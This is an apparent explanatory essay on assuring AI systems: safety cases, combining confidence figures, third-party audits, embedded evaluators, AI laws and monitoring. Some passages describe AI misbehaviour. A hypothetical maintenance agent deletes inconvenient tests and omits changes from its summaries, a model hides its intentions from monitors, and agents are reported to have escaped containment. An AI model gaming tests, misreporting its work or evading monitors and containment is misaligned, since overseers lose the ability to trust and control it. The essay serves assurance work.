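Suppose the company has tested its engineers with planted omissions and narrowed Claim C. The assessor is now left with a doubt of 0.02 about Claim A, 0.03 about Claim B and 0.10 about Claim C, where a doubt is her probability that the claim is false. Her doubt that all three hold is at most

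0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15

because the chance that at least one of several things is wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. This bound holds however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.144. If whatever would make Claim A or B false would also make Claim C false, it is 0.10. The assessor can therefore settle on a figure between 0.10 and 0.15 without knowing how the doubts depend on one another, and improving the evidence for Claim C would help her most.

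She also needs to include the sideclaim that Claims A, B and C cover everything important. If she is only 80% confident in it, her confidence in the top claim could be as low as 65%, with more of the doubt coming from a possible missing claim than from the three stated claims together.

Adding doubts works less well for long arguments. With fifty claims, each with a doubt of 0.02, the bound on total doubt reaches 1 and is useless. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended adding doubts or multiplying confidences throughout a case, but they no longer recommend it for general use, because the resulting confidence falls with every layer of the argument and depends little on how the argument works.

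Multiplying is still right when each claim depends on the one before it being true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer has to detect the attack, update its safety case and then remove the system. The researchers' confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Adding the doubts about each step gives more than 100%, which would leave no confidence. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each figure assumes the previous steps have succeeded, so the exact answer is the product, about 22%.

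A different calculation applies when the claim itself contains a rate. An assessor who is 95% confident that the agent deletes an inconvenient test on at most 1 ticket in 1,000 might expect a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that it does so on the next ticket. That ignores what happens if she is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the general formula

R = P·r + (1 − P)·r′

where P is her confidence in the argument, r the risk if the argument is correct, and r′ the risk if it is not. Her argument does not limit r′, so in the worst case the agent deletes a test every time and r′ is 1. The chance for the next ticket is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%.

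If an assessor is 1 − x confident that the failure rate is at most y, the probability of failure on the next use is at most x + y − xy. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and co-authors derived this bound in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). To guarantee a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 by showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that rate.

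The bound can be far too pessimistic. If she began with a uniform prior and saw 2,995 tickets without a deletion, she would be 95% confident that the deletion rate is at most 1 in 1,000, but her probability of a deletion on the next ticket would be only about 1 in 3,000. An agent that often deleted tests would almost certainly have done so during testing, so her remaining 5% of doubt is nearly all about rates slightly above the limit. The bound is the right choice when she doubts the testing method, because if the scorer cannot recognise a deleted test, the clean results are consistent with any deletion rate.

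### When a second kind of evidence helps

Three confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 can support very different conclusions, depending on whether they apply to pieces of evidence for a single claim or to claims that must all be true. The table uses Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, rounded where necessary.

| How the three subclaims relate to the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
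|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Exactly one of three equally likely situations will arise, and each subclaim covers one | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole parent claim, but for the same reasons | The highest of the three | 0.90 |
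| Each supports the whole parent claim, for independent reasons | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

An assessor who picks the wrong row can get an impossible result. For example, averaging her confidence in Claims A, B and C would give 95%, but the probability that all three hold can't exceed her 90% confidence in Claim C.

The last row shows why engineers like to combine a proof with tests. Suppose the assessor has a 5% doubt about Claim B given the proof alone, and a 10% doubt given only the engineers' attempts to write outside the directory. If the two kinds of evidence can mislead her only for unrelated reasons, her combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. That assumption is partly plausible. The engineers used the real operating system, so their tests could reveal an error in the proof's account of how the system follows links. The proof covers every path, including unusual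 ones the engineers may have overlooked.

Now suppose that the proof and the tests both assume that the customer's machine is set up like the company's, and that she thinks there is a 4% chance that it isn't. If it isn't, neither applies to the customer's machine. That 4% is part of her doubt about each, and combining them doesn't reduce it. Her combined doubt is about 4.1%, so the tests have reduced her doubt by less than one percentage point. Spending an hour checking the customer's settings would reduce it more than another month of attempts to escape.

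In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied a case that combines testing with formal verification. They found that adding a second line of evidence usually increases an assessor's confidence in a claim, but can sometimes reduce it, even when the new evidence entirely supports the claim.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An assessor has seen good early test results for Claim A and is 90% sure that the checks stayed hidden from the agent. If they did, she is 90% confident in the claim. If they leaked, the early results mean little and she is 50% confident, so her overall confidence is 86%. The company then tries 20 more tickets, and the agent resolves them all. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would do this only about one time in twenty, but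 an agent that had seen the checks would do it every time. The perfect score therefore raises her probability of a leak from 10% to about 71%, and her confidence in Claim A falls to about 64%.

### One number for a whole case

Several researchers have tried to calculate a single figure for how much confidence a whole case deserves. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined twelve such techniques in a 2016 report. They reproduced each technique's own worked example where they could, then changed it slightly to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no example to reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable.

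One technique gave the safety argument for a system with 21 hazards a sufficiency score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested it had not been eliminated. The score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable under the technique, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they next described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

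In another technique, lowering confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third technique assessed a list of hazards through a questionnaire about the people who compiled it. Two engineers known to be incompetent could score very well because they had worked independently, attended the workshops and had records of their competence, even if those records showed that they had none.

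The evidence for the techniques was thin. One team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the team's approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Another team tested its technique on 31 master's students but used the same data to set the technique's parameters. Graydon and Holloway concluded that none of the techniques should be used to help decide whether to put a critical system into service until somebody had shown that the technique's results were trustworthy.

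Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method escapes these counterexamples because it is applied last. If the evidence suggests that a hazard is still present, reviewers will reject the claim about it while checking the logic, and nobody will calculate anything until the developer has repaired the case. This is a good answer, but it means that the protection comes from the reviewers rather than the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their averages, too, barely respond to one weak claim among many, so if reviewers wrongly accept a weak claim, the resulting number will still be reassuring.

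They dismiss as contrived the objection that the result depends on how an engineer divides the hazards. If one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. A simpler reply is to weight each claim by its share of the risk. If the ten claims together keep the original claim's weight, the average is still 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway had noticed that the published examples about hazards always used equal weights, so the objection holds against those techniques as published but not against weighted averages in general.

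The new method can also produce odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing alone gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a second analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that an assessor is 90% confident in their independence, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. But the assessor still has the 95% from testing if the methods are not independent, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. A reviewer who accepted the 89.5% would conclude that the second analysis should lower confidence below 95%, and here, unlike in the example of the perfect score, there is no reason to think so.

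### Words or numbers

Describing risk in words instead of numbers can cause misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of sabotage by a model was "very low but not negligible", which readers could reasonably take to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a million. But numerical estimates can omit important concerns. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious worries about rubber seals in cold weather that they could not express as a probability, and managers relied on a numerical estimate that left those worries out.

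Numbers are safest for comparing options within one case. The assessor of the maintenance agent can say with some confidence that her largest stated doubt is about Claim C, even if the 0.10 should have been 0.05 or 0.15. She has much less reason to tell the customer that the top claim is 85% certain. In slides published by the security company NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield says the numbers are meant to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

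Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an argument that an AI model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but thought the attempt could improve the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models in place of experts in a Delphi process, in which panellists normally give estimates anonymously, see the others' answers and revise their own. This may well give similar figures each time, but it does not show that the figures are right, especially as different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

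An assessment is probably most useful when the assessor gives a range for each claim, explains what the doubt is about, and names the observation that would change her mind.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable AI models in 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues suggested that developers define the unacceptable outcomes, divide the system into parts and argue that neither the parts nor their interactions will cause those outcomes. They described four kinds of argument: that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the AI would behave well even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.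 Anthropic published sketches of such arguments that year and said that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, argued that much of the work on AI safety cases had adopted the term without the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument for its safety. They say the AI proposals mostly concern the moment of deployment, when a developer would argue that a finished model is safe because the developer has not found it doing anything dangerous. They also object to defending AI safety cases by citing the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, because that record doesn't support safety cases that leave out practices those industries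 consider essential.

Their alternative case covers two hazardous events: a model deceiving its developers about its aims, and a model helping people make weapons of mass destruction. It contains separate arguments for development, deployment and the period after deployment. To address the weapons risk, for example, a developer might train the model on human preferences so that it refuses dangerous requests, then train it to reason about safety rules to reduce the remaining risk.

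The criticism of timing seems right, but the comparison with engines is of limited help. An engineer can calculate how well a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, whereas AI developers know much less about how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour and have to rely more on tests of the result. Both forms of training try to make the same model refuse, and one cleverly worded request may defeat both, so nobody should multiply their probabilities of failure without evidence that they fail independently.

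In late September 2026, around the time it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI moved the argument to an earlier stage by setting out how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure this would be enough but thought full implementation would put the field "miles ahead" of where it was. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public.

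A case made before training cannot rest on tests of the finished model. At that stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It says that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them, but they do so less if the same problem could defeat several at once. A model that has learned to hide its intentions might pass the tests of its behaviour and also keep incriminating thoughts out of the reasoning that the monitors read. Cutting off the network does not depend on the model's honesty, so it adds more to the case than another monitor of the same kind would. However, OpenAI no longer relies on containment alone, because its agents escaped containment in July.

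### Arguments written to persuade

By the usual definitions, a safety case must be compelling, but an author can make a case more compelling without making the system any safer. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and the Nimrod's safety case is the standard example. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, has made a similar complaint about frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The reply is that a properly made case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

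The objection is about how people will write safety cases when a product launch depends on the outcome, and this reply only describes how they ought to write them. Assurance 2.0 offers a more practical answer. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), its users search for defeaters and can write a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false, to reduce confirmation bias. But a counter-case only helps if its author wants it to succeed, and an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch will tend to write one that is easy to answer.

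Collecting evidence without an argument has a similar weakness, because a developer can publish many favourable test results and never say which conclusion they support. With a written argument, a critic can at least point to the step that fails, as METR did when it rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions.

There is less evidence than one might expect that safety cases make systems safer. Early proposals for AI safety cases mostly cite their use in other industries. Clymer and colleagues count six British industries that use them, and Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in one popular notation. These figures show that regulators and engineers find safety cases worth having, but not how many accidents the cases prevented, because the same industries also had inspectors, better materials and decades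 of experience.

Graydon and Holloway note that accidents are rare and that companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential, which would make a historical comparison difficult. They still suggest compiling a large record to see whether the systems in which assessors had most confidence later had the fewest accidents. A cheaper experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about an AI system, with a few serious faults planted in it. One group would get an assurance case and the other would get the same test reports without an argument. Researchers would then count the faults each group found.

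## Who should make the assessment, and how long does it hold?

The company that sells the maintenance agent knows more about it than anyone else, because its engineers have the code, every test result and months of experience with the agent's failures. The company also has the most to gain from a favourable assessment, and it can get one without publishing anything false.

If the agent's true success rate is just under 80%, Claim A is false, but a test on 500 tickets will still support it by luck about one time in 40. If the company runs ten such tests, each with new tickets, its chance of at least one favourable result rises to about 22%, and it can publish only that one. The published figures will be genuine, but the customer can't learn about the other nine tests unless someone shows her the company's records.

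How much the choice of assessor matters depends on the evidence. It matters little for Claim B, because the customer can arrange her own check of the proof and its specification. For Claim A, she can choose the tickets and keep the checks secret from the company. Claim C depends on judgement, so she should prefer reviewers from outside the company. The company's engineers know what the agent tends to leave out of its summaries and may have started to see those omissions as unimportant.

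### Claims that outsiders can verify

Outsiders have less evidence to assess when the claim comes from a large AI developer. By 2020 many developers had published ethical principles, but few people outside a company could tell whether it followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments. They point out that airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

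*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* makes ten recommendations, including rewards for people who report safety flaws and public funding of computing power so that academics can check the industry's claims. It recommends only a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. It also warns that nobody can verify some important claims, and that verification does little good unless governments and standards bodies give developers a reason to behave well.

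Outside testing has since become common, though developers mostly set the terms. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and describes them as a supplement to its own. The Frontier Model Forum also sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work. This is reasonable, because an outsider with a few weeks of access cannot replace months of testing by the people who built the model. But outside testing is most valuable when the company has an incentive to reach the wrong conclusion, and developers may be least willing to accept it in those cases.

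When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies instead of single models, using the companies' most capable internal models and confidential information about how they monitored those models. The companies still decided which of that information METR could disclose.

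### Four levels of assurance

Readers of such reports need to know how much the assessors had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. In an audit, as the paper defines it, a third party with deep access to confidential information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and compares the developer's practices with relevant standards.

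| Level | What the auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the company tells them | Yes, as the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
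| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, though they cannot rule out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | The same, continuously | Too little for the company to deceive them about anything important | No |

The ten tests of the maintenance agent illustrate how the levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor might run the agent on some tickets and ask the company how many tests it had run before. At AAL-2, she would read the test records and interview the engineers who kept them. At AAL-4, she would have to establish that the company had no other records, perhaps by accounting for all the computing it had done. This difficulty helps explain why Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

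Auditors' access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates computing power, the minutes of its decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only on its premises and only to part of the audit team. Auditors should look at the company as a whole because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it, and because testing one component can miss a risk that arises from how the components interact.

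The proposed rules on independence would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait for a cooling-off period. Auditors should also be able to choose their own measures and criteria. The company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

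Several people who wrote this proposal work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if developers adopted it. That is a reason to look for objections from people who would not benefit from it.

### Cost, scarcity and dependence

When Illinois considered making audits compulsory, Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that they were an "expensive requirement" that would divert capital to lawyers and lobbyists, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). This objection to the Illinois bill is weak because the bill covers only developers with yearly revenues above $500 million, but it would be strong against a rule that made the seller of a maintenance agent pay for an audit at AAL-2.

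CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Accounting firms can check whether a company followed its written procedures, but probably fewer of them could tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. At least one evaluator, METR, has attracted substantial funding, raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August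 2026.

Auditors who lack good methods may fall back on checklists, as Brundage and colleagues also warn. The result could resemble the Nimrod's safety case, in which an independent adviser endorsed work it had not read.

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the client paying her can replace her. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. This removes only part of the dependence, because a developer that disliked a report could withdraw the access. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One option would be a common fund, with someone other than the developer appointing the auditor, but any such scheme also has to guarantee the auditor's access.

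Developers object most strongly on grounds of secrecy. To judge a risk, a reader may need the same information that a company regards as valuable intellectual property. In October 2026 two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

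None of this makes a company's unchecked statement better evidence than an imperfect audit. But the word "audited" can make weak evidence look strong, and that is the best reason to state the level of assurance alongside the result.

### What the law requires

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. From January 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and exceeds the law's revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report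 within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. An official who doubts a redaction may therefore have no way to check it.

The law also limits the auditor to checking whether the developer has complied with it, and chiefly with the safety framework that the developer wrote. The framework must cover certain topics, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets the thresholds. A company that promised little and kept its promises could therefore pass. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher fine is less than 0.6% of any covered company's yearly revenue.

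Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that California and New York have similar laws that do not require audits. AB 1405, a California bill of 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, where the public could report their misconduct. Such a register would make it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about her, but it would not by itself show that she is competent.

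The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, on the market, but this duty does not apply yet. For most uses that the act lists as high-risk, providers may do the assessment themselves. Biometric systems are the main exception, because their providers must use an outside body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Companies in Europe will thus often check themselves against detailed public requirements, unlike in Illinois, where outsiders will check companies against requirements that the companies largely write.

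On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

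### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord earlier in September, when their chief executives pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access. An outsider who tests only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures around a model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

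NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds access like an employee's, and so far only the METR team has it. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Under the January 2026 scheme, METR's arrangement looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1.

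Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them.

Under Anthropic's independence rules, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But its first embedded evaluator was to be Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and whose work Anthropic funds directly. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the laboratory.

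OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part shows how such work can start from explicit claims, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended. Six of its staff will spend four months checking whether:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control
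- strong tests do not draw out such subversion
- the models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

One attempt in OpenAI's internal records would refute the third claim. If the assessors find none, their conclusion will depend on how complete the records are and how much of them they can search.

The other arrangements vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement seems a lot like contract work.

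He calls the four assessors good choices but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo, for instance, may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

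Access to employees is also less useful if they are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

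A narrow scope is acceptable when the claims are narrow, and six people can probably check four claims better than they could check a whole company. But it would be harmful if OpenAI or its customers later cited the result as a general finding that OpenAI's models are safe. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already presents the four projects as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

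### Ariane 5

Even an excellent assessment by an independent expert can stop being valid as soon as the system is used in new conditions. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight, although its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4.

An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to a routine that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed within this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the number was too large to convert, so the guidance unit shut down. A backup unit running the same software had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then interpreted an error message as flight data and swung the engine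 nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They protected some and left others, including this one, unprotected because the physics of the flight or a large safety margin seemed to rule out a failure. They were right about Ariane 4, but the specification for the reused unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit against it. Another hundred successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because it arose from Ariane 5's different trajectory.

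### When to reopen an assessment

In its 2007 report, the National Research Council draws the general lesson that a modified system should count as a new one. If the company followed this rule literally, it would have to go through its 500 tickets again after correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. A written assurance case makes the rule practical by showing which claims depend on the part that changed.

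| What happens | Claim A (resolves 80% of tickets) | Claim B (writes only in its directory) | Claim C (complete summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company installs new model weights | Test again | The proof stands if the permission checker and its connections are unchanged | Review new summaries |
| The agent gets a new tool, such as a web browser | Test again, since it may now find answers online | Check that the tool cannot write files by another route | Check that summaries report what the agent did with the tool |
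| An administrator widens its permissions | Probably unaffected | Check every assumption about the operating system | Probably unaffected |
| A new team starts using it | Check that their tickets belong to the named class | Check how they have set up their machines | Review again, since newcomers may need facts that the old maintainers knew |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Check whether hostile text in a ticket could now mislead the agent | Try the attack on the checker | Check whether the attack can make the agent hide a change |

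The last row differs from the others because nothing about the agent has changed. If the attack works, it would have worked on the day of the original assessment, but the assessors did not know about it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want a finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would conduct regular in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes from day to day. Evidence does not weaken just because time passes, but a fixed expiry date is still a useful precaution because assumptions can become false without anyone noticing.

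Laws have begun to include such rules, but it is hard to decide which changes are large enough to count. Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, and certificates from outside bodies expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. Illinois requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model. As passed by the state's Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

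A reassessment should also check whether the evidence still supports the original claim, not only whether performance has changed significantly. Suppose the company updates the language model and runs the new agent on the same 500 tickets. The old version resolved 425. The new one fails on 25 of those but resolves 15 that the old one could not, so it resolves 415, or 83%. The drop is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance, and the company announces that the update made no significant difference. But the Wilson interval for 415 out of 500 runs from about 79.5% to 86.0%. Because this interval includes rates below 80%, the results for the new version no longer support Claim A.

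The company would need more tickets to settle the matter, and they should be new. If its engineers used the old tickets to decide which update to release, they may have chosen an agent that does unusually well on those tickets.

### Monitoring in use

Once the customer is using the agent, each ticket it handles provides more evidence. This evidence has an advantage over any earlier test because it comes from her own tickets, tools and colleagues. But a failure may do harm before anyone counts it.

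Monitoring reveals large changes quickly and small ones slowly. Suppose the agent handles 50 tickets a week and normally fails on 15% of them. That is an average of 7.5 failures a week, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If an update raises the failure rate to 25%, the customer can expect 12 or 13 failures in the first week, which should make her suspicious. After four weeks she can expect about 50 failures instead of the usual 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate rises only to 17%, the expected excess will take about six months to reach two standard deviations, and by then the company will probably have updated the agent again.

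These figures hold only if someone notices each failure. If a monitor detects only half of the cases in which the agent deletes an inconvenient test, then 2,995 tickets without an alarm support a deletion rate of at most about 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. The customer can estimate the share of deletions the monitor misses by planting some herself.

She can often monitor an assumption with less work than the claim itself. At the earlier success rates of 95% on simple tickets and 60% on difficult ones, the agent will resolve 80% or more overall as long as at least 57% of the tickets are simple. She can check this by sorting incoming tickets into simple and difficult, without judging any repairs, and can have the assessment reopen automatically if the share of simple tickets falls below, say, 60%.

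The company will usually run the monitor, which again raises the question of who should check it. OpenAI has had METR test one of its monitors and has provisionally agreed to another such test. For Claim B, the customer can do her own check without relying on the company or an outside tester. She can have her own operating system record every write and store the record on a machine that the agent cannot reach, then search it for writes to files outside the assigned directory. If she finds one, Claim B is false, regardless of the proof.

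## How well supported are the published claims about current AI models?

A system card is the report in which a developer publishes its tests of a model and its judgements about the model's safety. An assessor can read it as a set of claims and ask what each one covers, what would refute it, and who besides the developer has checked it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published documents about their models in September and November 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November and presents one model under two names, with stricter safeguards in Fable than in Mythos. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers GPT-6.2 Astra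 and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, "but not CB-2 capabilities (relating to the synthesis of novel weapons)". Its reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This argument works only if Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 correctly and those weaknesses would hold back someone trying to make a weapon.

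*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by thezvi, gives some numbers behind the same claim for Mythos 5.2. Teams used the model to plan biological projects, and graders scored their reports. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the claim. However, the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished without the model in the 16 hours allowed.

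The commentary accepts that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but raises the question of what score would have put it above. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would cross the threshold, a score of 3 would be much more informative. Without such a figure, the verdict depends on how serious Anthropic's experts think the model's weaknesses are.

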